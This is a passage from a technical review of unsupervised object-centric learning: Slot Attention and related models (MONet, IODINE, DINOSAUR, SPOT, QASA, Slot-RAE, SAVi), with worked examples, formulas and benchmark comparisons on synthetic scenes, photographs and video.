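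The decision to stop is either yes or no, so it does not change smoothly with the network's weights, and training has to rely on a noisy estimate of which weight changes would help. AIR also failed to count three digits after training on at most two. A variant that received the difference between the image and what it had drawn so far did much better. Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) point out in *MONet* that AIR cannot represent a background or one object in front of another, because it adds its drawings together.

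Their own system, MONet, replaces the windows with masks that it peels off in sequence. It keeps track of the scope s, the share of each pixel that no mask has claimed yet, which starts at 1. At step k an attention network outputs a fraction α for each pixel, and then

m_k = s_{k−1} · α_k and s_k = s_{k−1} · (1 − α_k).

If the network assigns 0.7 of a pixel to the first mask and half of the remainder to the second, those masks hold 0.7 and 0.15. The last mask takes whatever is left, here 0.15. A single autoencoder then encodes and redraws the region under each mask in a separate pass. Errors outside the mask are not penalized, so the autoencoder can draw the hidden part of a covered object, and it often did so plausibly.

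Burgess and colleagues also tested whether the reconstruction objective favors dividing an image into objects. They supplied the autoencoder with masks for images of a room containing up to three objects. With the true masks of the objects, walls and floor, it reconstructed the images better than when it had to encode everything in one pass. With masks taken from a different image, it did worse than in either case. A small network apparently makes better use of its weights when it can apply them to one object after another. But because the correct masks were supplied, the experiment doesn't show that training will find them.

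MONet needs one pass per mask, and Burgess and colleagues trained it for a million iterations. Each mask also depends on the ones before it, so the slots have different roles. IODINE, the system in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019), removes this dependence on order. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) explains that IODINE draws images in the same way as MONet but starts with a guess about the whole image and refines it. It models each pixel as a mixture of the slots' predictions. In each round, IODINE draws the image from its current slots, compares the drawing with the real pixels and adjusts all the slots together. This handles occlusion well, but IODINE must decode and encode the entire image in every round. Training took about seven days on eight graphics processors.

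### One round of Slot Attention

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) kept the repeated refinement but used image features instead of pixels. A network first produces a feature vector for each location in the image, with information about its position added. Each round of refinement then compares the slots with these vectors, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the image.

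The starting slots are random draws from one bell curve, whose mean and spread the system learns. Three learned transformations, k, q and v, bring inputs and slots to a common length D. For input x_i and slot s_j, the module computes a match score, turns the scores into shares, and averages the inputs by share:

1. Score: M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D.
2. Share: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where the sum runs over the slots.
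3. Update: u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij.

The second step is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. A small recurrent network then combines the update u_j with the old contents of the slot. The module repeats these steps three times.

Suppose an image has three places, two on a red apple and one on a green pear. Each input vector gives the strength of red and of green. The slots start at A = (0.6, 0.2) and B = (0.4, 0.2). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the learned transformations and the division by √D, and let the update replace the slot.

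| Input | Score with A | Score with B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, (4, 0) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Apple, (3, 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Pear, (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.84. Dividing each share by this total gives weights of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, and the weighted mean of the inputs is (2.56, 1.44). Slot B's shares add up to 1.16, and its weighted mean is (1.98, 2.02). In the second round, A's shares of the three inputs become 0.91, 0.76 and 0.09. In the third they are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.00, so A holds the apple and B holds the pear.

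Both slots started out matching the apple better than the pear. B ended up with the pear because A scored higher on both apple inputs, which left B with smaller shares of those inputs. The slots compete because the shares of each input sum to 1 across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others.

Ordinary attention applies the softmax over the inputs instead, so each slot's attention sums to 1 across the inputs. With the same starting values, both slots would move towards the apple, and by the second round each would give the pear less than 0.1 percent of its attention. Normalising over the slots prevents this, because the attention to each input, including the pear, must sum to 1 across the slots. The division in the third step keeps the update from growing with the area a slot covers, which Locatello and colleagues found made the procedure more stable.

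The slots are interchangeable because they share all their learned weights and start from the same distribution. If A and B swapped starting values, the apple would end up in B and the pear in A, and nothing else would change. This means no slot can specialise in apples or in the left side of the image, and a user can add slots after training by drawing more starting values. The random start is also necessary because two slots with identical starting values would receive identical shares and updates in every round and never separate.

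Slot Attention works much like soft k-means clustering. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In soft k-means, a point can belong partly to several centres. Slot Attention uses slots as the centres, but it learns how to measure similarity and how to update the slots. Training can therefore change the features until the clusters correspond to objects, whereas k-means on raw colours could only find regions of similar colour.

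### Drawing the slots

The learning signal comes from a decoder that processes each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of an empty grid, adds the coordinates, and runs a small image network over the grid to produce a colour and a mask score for each pixel. At each pixel, a softmax across the slots turns the scores into masks, which weight the colours when they are blended. If the apple slot outputs red with a mask score of 2 and the pear slot outputs green with a score of 0, the masks are 0.88 and 0.12 and the pixel is mostly red. The training loss is the squared difference between the blended image and the original.

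This loss has no term for objects. The limited size of the slots encourages the network to keep each object in one slot, because an object divided between two slots takes up more numbers than one kept whole.

The competition can also produce groupings without a decoder. Locatello and colleagues trained the module to predict the shape, material, colour, size and position of every object in a scene, using labels for these properties but no masks. The attention shares alone then segmented scenes of up to ten objects with a foreground ARI of 78.

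### Results on synthetic scenes

Researchers in this field mostly test on computer-generated images, because the program that draws a scene also supplies the true masks. The older datasets contain plain shapes, while the newer ones add texture and scanned objects.

| Collection | Contents | Objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes | Flat blocks made of four squares | 3 |
| Multi-dSprites | Flat coloured shapes that can overlap, on a plain background | Up to 5 |
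| CLEVR | Geometric solids with shadows and reflections | Up to 10 |
| CLEVR6 | The CLEVR images with the fewest objects | Up to 6 |
| ClevrTex | Textured solids on complex backgrounds | About 10 |
| MOVi-C | Scanned real objects | 3 to 10 |
| MOVi-E | Scanned real objects in crowded scenes | 11 to 23 |

Locatello and colleagues compared their method with published results for IODINE and MONet on the first two collections and CLEVR6. They also built a baseline, Slot MLP, which replaces Slot Attention with a plain network that outputs a fixed, ordered list of slots. The scores are foreground ARI in percent.

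| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Slot Attention's large lead over Slot MLP shows that a decoder with separate slots is not enough and that how the encoder fills the slots matters a great deal. But Slot Attention was at most about one point better than the best earlier system on each collection. Its larger advantage was efficiency. Training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with about seven days for IODINE, and one processor could handle 64 images at a time instead of 4.

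The table makes the method look slightly better than it is, for two reasons. The Tetrominoes average excludes one of the five training runs, in which the model learned to divide the image into stripes. The team notes that such a run is easy to spot because its reconstruction error is much higher. Slot Attention also tended to spread the background over all the slots instead of giving it its own slot, and foreground ARI does not penalise this.

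Since the objects in these collections have uniform colours, a method might score well by grouping pixels of the same colour. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training a model on a greyscale version of CLEVR6. It still scored 98.5, so the method does not depend on hue. But greyscale images keep differences in brightness and shading. The method scored 69.4 on white shapes against a black background, where only outlines are available and overlapping shapes merge into one silhouette. IODINE scored 64.8 on the same images, with large differences between runs.

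The team trained a model with seven slots on images of up to six objects, then tested it with eleven slots on images of up to ten. It still separated the objects well. Running more than three rounds at test time improved the scores, especially on the more crowded scenes. MONet had similarly been trained on rooms with one to three objects and could segment rooms with six when it ran for extra steps.

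### Too many slots or too few

In all these tests, the researchers knew how many objects the images contained, so they trained with a suitable number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the number is unsuitable. It examined 225 combinations of training and testing slot numbers on CLEVR, with three training runs for each.

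ARI cannot distinguish a model that splits objects from one that merges them, so it has been divided into two scores, precision and recall. Precision measures what fraction of the pixel pairs that the model groups together belong to the same object. Recall measures what fraction of the pairs that belong together the model has grouped. Both are corrected for chance as ARI is. On the six-pixel strip with the apple and the pear, a model that keeps the pear whole but splits pixel 3 from the apple has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.55. Merging objects lowers precision instead of recall.

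CLEVR scenes need up to eleven slots, ten for the objects and one for the background. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained with many more, precision stayed near its maximum but recall fell, because the model used the spare slots to split objects, for example into the sides of a cube. When they trained with far too few, both scores fell, and the model merged some objects and split others, placing pieces of different objects in the same slot. Choosing a better number of slots at test time fixed neither problem. A model trained with about the right number tolerated extra slots at test time. The same pattern appeared with two related models and on four other datasets.

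Splitting follows from the training loss. Three slots give the model three times as many numbers to describe a cube as one slot does, so the reconstruction can only improve, and the loss doesn't penalize the extra slots. Splitting also fits the counting argument behind the identifiability theorem, which fails when the slots have more capacity than they need. Because splitting can improve reconstruction, reconstruction quality is a poor guide to the right number of slots. Across the models, it had a correlation of 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI.

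Changing the task helped more than changing the architecture. When the models had to predict how a scene looks from another viewpoint, they split objects noticeably only when they had far more slots than they needed, such as 48 for scenes that need five. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the parts of an object never vary independently between views, so a model gains nothing by storing them separately. But training on this task requires several images of each scene.

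### Deleting, selecting and merging slots

Recent fixes let the number of slots vary with the image. The tests mostly use photographs, where reconstructing pixels works poorly, so the systems reconstruct the features of a self-supervised encoder instead. The usual score is mean best overlap, which finds the highest IoU between each true mask and any predicted mask, then averages these values.

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots. It keeps a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors collected during training. The system first runs Slot Attention and matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only the first. The remaining prototypes become the starting values for a second run of Slot Attention. Noise added to the features, which fades to zero over the rounds, helps the slots move from the general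 prototype to the particular object.

With seven initial slots on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, MetaSlot reached a mean best overlap of 29.5, compared with 27.7 for ordinary Slot Attention, and an ARI over the whole image of 22.4, compared with 17.2. Without the deletion step, the overlap was 28.5, so that step accounts for a little over half of the gain in overlap. The step can also delete a correct slot when an image contains two objects of the same kind. Liu and colleagues report that one prototype consistently matched umbrellas, so two slots that correctly held different umbrellas could both match it, and the system would delete one of the slots.

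Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, select slots by how cleanly they claim their territory. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest share of it, and its quality is the fraction of its total attention that falls on patches it wins:

Q_j = Σ (a_ij over the patches that slot j wins) / Σ (a_ij over all patches).

In the second round of the apple and pear example, slot A has a quality of 1.67/1.76, or 0.95. Slot B wins only the pear but still has 0.24 of one apple input and 0.09 of the other, so its quality is 0.74.

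During training, QASA starts with more slots than any image should need, 33 for COCO. It selects slots in order of quality until the chosen ones cover 80 percent of the patches, skipping any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. Only the chosen slots contribute substantially to the reconstruction. At test time, all the slots compete without this selection step, and those that win no patches drop out. An earlier method, AdaSlot, instead added a penalty to the loss for every slot in use. Ouyang and colleagues argue that this penalty works against the reconstruction goal, which favours more slots.

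On COCO, a model with 33 slots and no selection had a mean best overlap of 25.5. Selecting for coverage alone did not help. Adding the quality score raised the overlap to 35.0, and skipping redundant slots raised it to 36.7. SPOT, a strong system with a fixed number of slots, scored 35.0. MetaSlot scored 29.5, but it used a simpler decoder and a different encoder. QASA scored 33.6 with the simpler type of decoder, so the decoder accounts for a good part of the difference. On the synthetic MOVi collections, SPOT scored slightly higher than QASA, with 40.1 against 39.1 on MOVi-E. A carefully chosen fixed number of slots can still be better when the object counts are known.

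Both methods discard what the rejected slots contain. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, combine slots instead. They compute a soft version of IoU for every pair of slots from their shares p and q of each patch:

overlap = Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq).

If the highest overlap exceeds a threshold, the system adds the two attention maps and averages the two vectors, weighting each by its total attention. It then recalculates the overlaps and repeats the process until no pair's overlap exceeds the threshold. The system estimates this threshold from the overlaps during training.

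On PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs, merging raised the mean best overlap of a Slot Attention system called DINOSAUR from 44.0 to 47.8. Merging only at test time gave 46.0. On MOVi-C, merging during training raised the score from 42.4 to 48.4. Combining the slots seems to matter in itself. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues switched off the redundant slots instead of merging them, a version of the score that compares whole categories stayed at its original 51.2, while merging raised it to 55.3.

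The overlap formula limits which errors merging can correct. If two slots each hold half of every patch on an apple, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or one third, which is the highest value possible when shares sum to 1. If one slot holds the left half of the apple and the other holds the right half, their overlap is zero and they stay separate. Merging can therefore combine slots that share the same patches, but it does not directly repair an object split cleanly between slots, such as a cube whose sides are in separate slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also started with a number of slots chosen for each dataset, from 7 for PASCAL VOC to 25 for MOVi-E.

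### Starting from the image instead of from noise

Because the random starting values contain no information about the image, a slot often takes parts of several objects in the first round, and later rounds have to separate them. One remedy, BO-QSA, gives each slot its own learned starting distribution. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on COCO, this raised mean best overlap from 27.7 to 28.3 but lowered foreground ARI from 38.6 to 35.0. It also makes the slots less interchangeable, since a slot added after training has no learned distribution to start from. Zimmermann and colleagues found no difference between random and learned starting values for models that reconstruct their input, but random values worked better for models that predict another view.

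Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*, keep the initial vectors but adapt them to the image before the first round, a step they call preheating. A small attention network takes these vectors and the image features and learns to predict what the slots will contain after the last round. It trains on the finished slots, so it needs no labels. As the slots improve, they become better training targets, which improves the predictions used to start the slots. Preheating adds about a third to the computation of the three rounds.

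To check the mechanism, Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of rounds at test time. A model trained with preheating lost only a little accuracy when it ran a single round, but one trained without it almost stopped working. On COCO, their full system reached a mean best overlap of 33.2 and a whole-image ARI of 26.2, compared with 31.1 and 22.0 for DIAS, the system they built on. They removed two of DIAS's own refinements from both systems to make the comparison fair.

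The result was less favourable on ClevrTex, where mean best overlap fell from 63.3 to 60.0, although foreground ARI rose slightly. Preheating also leaves the number of slots unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues state that it does nothing to prevent splitting or merging when that number is wrong.

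## Choosing what to reconstruct in real photographs

MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention all learned by reconstructing their input pixel by pixel. This worked on images of plain coloured solids, but on photographs Slot Attention divided the picture into stripes and blocks that had little to do with the objects. Researchers solved much of this problem by changing what the slots have to reconstruct, without changing how the slots compete.

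### What a pixel loss rewards

Suppose a mug and a book stand near a window, and each has a lit side with a brightness of 9 and a shaded side with a brightness of 1. For simplicity, suppose also that there are two slots, each storing a single brightness for everything it covers. If each slot covers one object, the best value for both slots is 5. All four sides are then off by 4, so the total squared error is 4 × 16 = 64. If one slot covers both lit sides and the other covers both shaded sides, the error is 0.

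Real slots hold many numbers and can encode some shading. But bark, fabric or fur has more detail than a slot can store, so assigning slots to regions of similar colour still reduces reconstruction error. In images of plain solids, those regions happen to be the objects.

In *CLEVRTEX*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) tested models on scenes without this coincidence. They kept CLEVR's layout of three to ten objects on a backdrop, but covered the objects and the backdrop with 60 materials such as brickwork, forest floor and woven metal. The materials also deform the shapes, adding bumps and sometimes holes. The team trained models on 40,000 of these images and scored them by mean IoU, which counts the background as well as the objects. They also tested the trained models on camouflaged scenes, in which the objects and the backdrop share one material.

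| Method | Mean IoU, CLEVR | Mean IoU, ClevrTex | Mean IoU, camouflaged | Reconstruction error, ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9 | 42.3 | 17.6 | 383 |
| IODINE | 45.1 | 29.2 | 17.5 | 340 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 254 |
| MONet | 30.7 | 19.8 | 10.5 | 146 |

The slot models' CLEVR scores look low mainly because mean IoU, unlike foreground ARI, penalises slots that spread onto the background. Slot Attention's score also varied by about 25 points between training runs.

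Among these four methods, those that redrew the textured scenes more accurately were worse at separating the objects (see the last column). GNM, which places windows on objects much as AIR does, drew the least accurate pictures and found the most objects. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing detail may help more than representing it. On camouflaged scenes, the models tended to put lighter and darker areas in different slots.

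Slot Attention segmented scenes worse when the texture was on the objects than when it was behind them. With plain objects on textured backgrounds, its mean IoU was 62.6, well above its score on ordinary CLEVR.

### Altering photographs until the models succeed

ClevrTex is still synthetic. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, instead simplified real photographs step by step. They first defined seven measures of complexity, four for objects and three for backgrounds. One object measure is the average change in brightness between neighbouring pixels inside an object. Another is concavity, the share of an object's convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains the object) that the object does not fill. The other two compare the average colours and the sizes of the objects in an image. Real objects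 were more textured, more irregular, more alike in colour and more varied in size than synthetic ones.

They then trained more than 200 models from scratch on small images with two to six objects each. The score was average precision, which counts a predicted mask as correct only if its IoU with a true mask exceeds 0.5. For the main tests they painted the background black, so the models only had to separate the objects from one another. Slot Attention scored 91.7 on CLEVR and 0.8 on COCO.

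To find the cause, Yang and Yang altered the COCO objects and retrained the models on each version.

| Change to the COCO objects | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Each object painted in its average colour | 34.5 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Dents in the outline filled in | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Clearly different textures for different objects | 80.0 | 40.8 | 31.8 |
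| Objects scaled to similar sizes | 14.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| All four changes | 76.2 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

Colour matters most, but its role varies by model. MONet mainly needs objects to differ from one another in colour, while IODINE benefits about equally from colour differences between objects and uniform colour within them. Slot Attention needs several changes at once. It scored 84.2 without uniform colours when the objects had different textures, filled-in outlines and similar sizes. Texture inside an object is therefore not an obstacle as long as the object stands out clearly from its neighbours.

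Backgrounds add a separate difficulty. Slot Attention's precision on COCO was 0.0 with the original backgrounds restored. Replacing each background with its average colour let the model find the background in almost every image, but raised its precision on the objects to only 8.2.

The experiment shows that differences in appearance are enough to explain the failure. It also casts some doubt on the earlier successes, since a model that works only when colour and outline reveal the objects may have learned little else about them.

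### Reconstructing features instead of colours

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) kept Slot Attention but changed what the model reconstructs. Its system, DINOSAUR, uses a vision transformer that another team had trained with DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, on ImageNet, a large photo collection in which most pictures show one main object.

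An image passes through DINOSAUR as follows:

1. The frozen transformer turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each with a feature vector h. "Frozen" means that its weights no longer change.
2. A small network transforms these vectors, and Slot Attention divides them among six or seven slots.
3. A decoder predicts the feature vector of every patch from the slots.
4. Training minimises the squared difference ‖y − h‖² between the predicted vectors y and the original ones.
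5. The decoder also supplies a mask for each slot, which the system enlarges to the size of the photograph.

The system reconstructs the encoder's description of the photograph rather than the photograph itself. The earlier example of the mug and the book shows why this helps. If the encoder describes each side by two numbers, the first depending on the kind of object and the second on the light, the mug's sides might become (4, 1) and (4, 0), and the book's (0, 1) and (0, 0). With one slot per object, each side is off by 0.5 in its second number, for a total squared error of 1. With one slot for the lit sides and one for the shaded sides, each side is off by 2 in its first number, for a total of 16, so grouping by object now gives the smaller error.

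The argument depends on features that vary little within an object and a lot between objects. Seitzer and colleagues found that four self-supervised methods all produced suitable targets, with mean best overlaps on COCO between 27.6 and 28.1. In a separate comparison, features from a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures scored 26.3, compared with 31.6 for DINO features.

They also checked that the target, and not simply the better encoder, makes the difference. When they gave Slot Attention the same DINO transformer but asked it to reconstruct pixels, it produced striped masks, whether they froze the transformer's weights or trained them. In the opposite test, they trained an ordinary image network from random weights to reconstruct DINO features, and it reached a mean best overlap of 27.9 on COCO, compared with 27.7 for the frozen transformer.

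With its best decoder, DINOSAUR reached a mean best overlap of 31.6 on COCO and 44.0 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 17.2 and 24.6 for Slot Attention trained on pixels. DINOSAUR was the first slot model to find objects in varied everyday photographs without labels, motion or depth.

The masks were still rough. Yang and Yang trained a version of DINOSAUR on their COCO images with the backgrounds left in. Its foreground ARI was 51.1 and its mean best overlap 27.0, but its average precision was only 1.7, because few masks passed the overlap threshold of 0.5 and the model often split the background into several masks. The images were hard even for Mask R-CNN, a standard network trained on human-drawn masks, which had an average precision of 11.3.

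### One decoder for each slot or one for all

Seitzer and colleagues compared two decoders. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each slot separately. It produces masks the same way the original Slot Attention decoder does, but predicts features instead of colours.

The second is an autoregressive transformer, which predicts the patches one after another. For each patch, it uses all the slots and the features of the earlier patches. It has no built-in masks, so the system takes them from the attention weights between each patch and the slots.

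| Photographs | Decoder | Foreground ARI | Overlap with objects | Overlap with categories | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| COCO | Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 0.16 |
| PASCAL VOC | MLP | 24.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 0.33 |
| PASCAL VOC | Transformer | 24.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 0.17 |

"Overlap with categories" merges all true masks of one category before comparing them with the predictions, so two people count as one region. The transformer gains most on this score because it tends to put similar objects in the same slot. The MLP separates them more often, which raises its foreground ARI on COCO, but its masks fit less tightly.

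The features themselves make such merging more likely. If the book in the example were a second mug, its sides would also be (4, 1) and (4, 0). One slot could then describe both mugs with the same error as two, so separating them would not improve the reconstruction.

An autoregressive decoder can often predict the next patch without much help from the slots, because neighbouring patches usually resemble each other. SPOT, which Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this harder by changing the order in which the decoder predicts the patches.

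SPOT also adds self-training. A teacher model is trained in the usual way, and then a student model learns both to reconstruct the features and to match the teacher's masks. The masks are compared with a cross-entropy loss, which is large where a patch gets little of the student's attention from the slot the teacher assigned it to. This loss trains the grouping step directly, whereas in DINOSAUR that step learns only through the reconstruction error. Mean best overlap rose from 44.0 to 48.1 on PASCAL VOC and from 31.6 to 34.7 on COCO, but foreground ARI on PASCAL VOC fell from 24.8 to 19.7.

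Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) changed the input to the slots in *MUFASA*. Earlier systems use only the encoder's last layer, but different layers make different mistakes. In one photograph, the tenth layer led to a single slot for a person and a dog, while later layers separated them but added noise in the background. MUFASA runs Slot Attention separately on each of the last four layers, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and combines them with a small network. Adding it to SPOT raised the overlap on PASCAL VOC to 51.3 but left the COCO result practically unchanged at 34.8. Bock and colleagues note that the combined system still tends to merge several people into one slot.

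### Diffusion decoders and faithful images

Neither decoder in DINOSAUR was built to produce pictures. Removing an object from a photo, or moving it into another photograph, requires a decoder that can generate a convincing image from a changed set of slots. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, are the usual choice.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *Slot-RAE*, apply diffusion to the encoder's features instead of to the image. During training, the system mixes the clean features F₀ with random noise ε:

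F_t = √a · F₀ + √(1 − a) · ε.

The number *a* falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level *t* increases. A transformer that can attend to the slots learns to predict the noise. When *a* is close to 0, the noisy features contain almost no information about the photograph, so the transformer has to rely on the slots. A second loss trains one of the transformer's early layers to reproduce the clean features. A separate, frozen decoder can turn the finished features into a picture.

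Slot-RAE reached an instance-level mean IoU of 49.0 on PASCAL VOC. This metric is slightly stricter than mean best overlap because true objects and predicted masks are matched one to one before averaging. Slot-RAE scored highest among the unsupervised methods that Chapin and colleagues compared, which did not include SPOT or MUFASA. SPOT with MUFASA scored 49.4 using an older encoder, although Bock and colleagues report the score for the better of two sets of masks, one from Slot Attention and one from the decoder.

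Part of Slot-RAE's result comes from its newer encoder, DINOv3. With that encoder, DINOSAUR's transformer decoder scored 43.8 on PASCAL VOC, so the diffusion decoder added about five points. But with DINOv2 features on COCO, a diffusion decoder lowered mean best overlap from 33.3 to 29.1, so a better generator is not always better at finding objects.

Comparisons with other diffusion systems suggest a similar trade-off. GLASS and CODA build on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images, and GLASS also uses automatically written captions. Both produce better masks than Slot-RAE but less faithful reconstructions. GLASS, for instance, sometimes changes what is on a cake or the colour of a surfer. On a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images, where lower is better, Slot-RAE scored 10.1, CODA 14.0 and GLASS 21.5.

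Slot size has a smaller effect of the same kind. Slot-RAE produced slightly better masks on COCO with slots of 256 numbers than with slots of 768 (32.8 versus 32.3), but the larger slots produced better pictures.

Editing also reveals errors that a mask score may not reflect. When Chapin and colleagues deleted the slot for a person, the new picture sometimes still contained floating hands.

### Scores in late 2026

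The table gives mean best overlap with individual objects. The systems use different encoders, so small differences mean little.

| System | What guides the slots | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Pixels | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| DINOSAUR | DINO features | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| SPOT | DINO features and a teacher's masks | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | The same, from four encoder layers | 51.3 | 34.8 |
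| Slot-RAE | DINOv3 features | 50.1 | 32.3 |
| CODA | Stable Diffusion | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| GLASS | Stable Diffusion and captions | 58.9 | 40.6 |

The best unsupervised slot model on PASCAL VOC is SPOT with MUFASA and smaller patches, which scores 51.8. The best on COCO is QASA, by Ouyang and colleagues, which selects its slots by quality and scores 36.7. Using text adds several points.

An overlap of 37 is still far from an accurate outline. A predicted mask and a true mask of equal area with an IoU of 0.37 share only 54 percent of that area. PASCAL VOC is easier because many of its pictures contain a single large object. On crowded photographs, the gains since 2022 amount to only about five points.

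These scores also come mostly from models trained and tested on the same collection. In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) tested models on unfamiliar images, using a benchmark they built from seven synthetic and real collections. Training on varied real photographs helped most. Seitzer and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. A DINOSAUR model trained on COCO located at least one object in 78 percent of PASCAL VOC pictures, compared with 70 percent for a model trained on PASCAL VOC itself.

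Didolkar's team also found a way to fine-tune the encoder, that is, to continue its training for the new task. When Seitzer and colleagues had tried fine-tuning, the slots no longer focused on objects. The new procedure improved object discovery and transferred well to image collections the model had not seen.

### Had the encoder already found the objects?

Some of the grouping in DINOSAUR's slots may already be present in the DINO features. As a baseline, Seitzer and colleagues applied k-means, which has no learned slots, directly to the DINO features of MOVi-C, the synthetic collection of scanned objects. Its mean best overlap was 38.5, almost the same as DINOSAUR's 39.1. But its foreground ARI was 48.9, against 68.6 for DINOSAUR, so the slots were much better at keeping the objects apart.

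The network trained from random weights is only a partial answer to the sceptic. It shows that the slots do not need a pretrained encoder as input, but its targets still came from one, DINO, so information about objects in DINO's features could reach the slots through the loss.

Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025) removed the pretrained target as well, in *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*. Their system, OCEBO, starts with random weights throughout. Its target encoder is a running average of the slot model's encoder, so the targets improve as the model does. At first the targets contain almost no information, which can make the slots collapse. OCEBO therefore compares two views of each image and trains only on patches that are informative enough.

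After training on 241,000 COCO images, OCEBO found objects about as well as models whose frozen encoders had learned from hundreds of millions of images. Models can therefore find objects without a pretrained encoder. But like DINO, OCEBO learns by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the grouping comes from the slots and how much from self-distillation.

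## Motion and object identity over time

Two identical mugs have nearly the same features, so a model that reconstructs features can describe both with one slot. Video can separate them because it shows motion, which a still image lacks. If someone slides one mug across the table, its pixels move together while the other mug's pixels stay still. Parts that move together probably belong together, a principle known as the Gestalt law of common fate.

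Researchers usually describe motion by optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing how far and in which direction its content moves between two frames. Suppose two mugs each have a lit half and a shaded half, and one mug moves 4 pixels to the right. The flow is 4 on both halves of that mug and 0 on both halves of the other. If each of two slots predicts a single number, using one slot per mug gives an error of 0. With one slot for the lit halves and one for the shaded halves, the best prediction is 2 everywhere, which is off by 2 on each of the four halves, for a total squared error of 4 × 2² = 16. If the slots predicted brightness instead, grouping by light and shade would give an error of 0.

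Video also adds a second task, because a network has to keep track of which object is which from one frame to the next.

### Predicting flow and depth

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2021) extended Slot Attention to video with a system called SAVi. In each frame, Slot Attention updates the slots from the image features. A predictor network then lets the slots exchange information and estimates their contents for the next frame. These estimates replace the usual starting values, so a slot that represented a mug starts the next frame with an estimate of that mug. The decoder predicts optical flow instead of colours. Because flow is only a training target, the trained model can also segment scenes in which nothing moves.

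Kipf and colleagues tested SAVi on synthetic clips of up to ten scanned objects in front of photographic backgrounds. When the model was trained to reconstruct colours, its slots covered fixed patches or stripes of the picture. When it was trained to predict optical flow and also received a box around each object in the first frame, its foreground ARI was 77.4. A single point per object worked as well as a box, and flow estimated by another network worked about as well as the simulator's exact flow. K-means applied directly to the flow scored only 32.6, even though it started from the objects' true centres.

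SAVi's results were much worse without first-frame hints. The hints also determine whether SAVi groups things as one object or several, which the images alone don't settle. For example, one object in the collection is a pair of green fists. SAVi tracked the fists with one slot when given a single box around both, and with two slots when given a box around each.

When the camera is still, flow is zero for every object at rest, so it doesn't help separate those objects from the background. Each clip in the synthetic collection MOVi-D has one to three moving objects and 10 to 20 resting ones. SAVi's mean IoU was 43.1 on MOVi-C, where all the objects start out moving, but 22.7 on MOVi-D. Repeating the first frame's boxes scored 42.8 on MOVi-D. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) added depth, the distance from the camera to each pixel, as a training target. Depth separates a parked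 car from the wall behind it. Together with a larger encoder and randomly cropped training clips, this raised the score on MOVi-D to 48.3. On MOVi-E, where the camera also moves, the score rose from 30.7 to 47.1.

SAVi++ also worked on real driving videos, with depth from a laser scanner. Its predicted boxes had a mean IoU of 49.7 with the true ones, compared with 44.3 for repeating the first-frame boxes and 67.6 for a model trained with labels. The improvement over repeating the boxes is modest, and SAVi++ still needed first-frame boxes and scanner depth, neither of which comes with most video.

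### Predicting where features move

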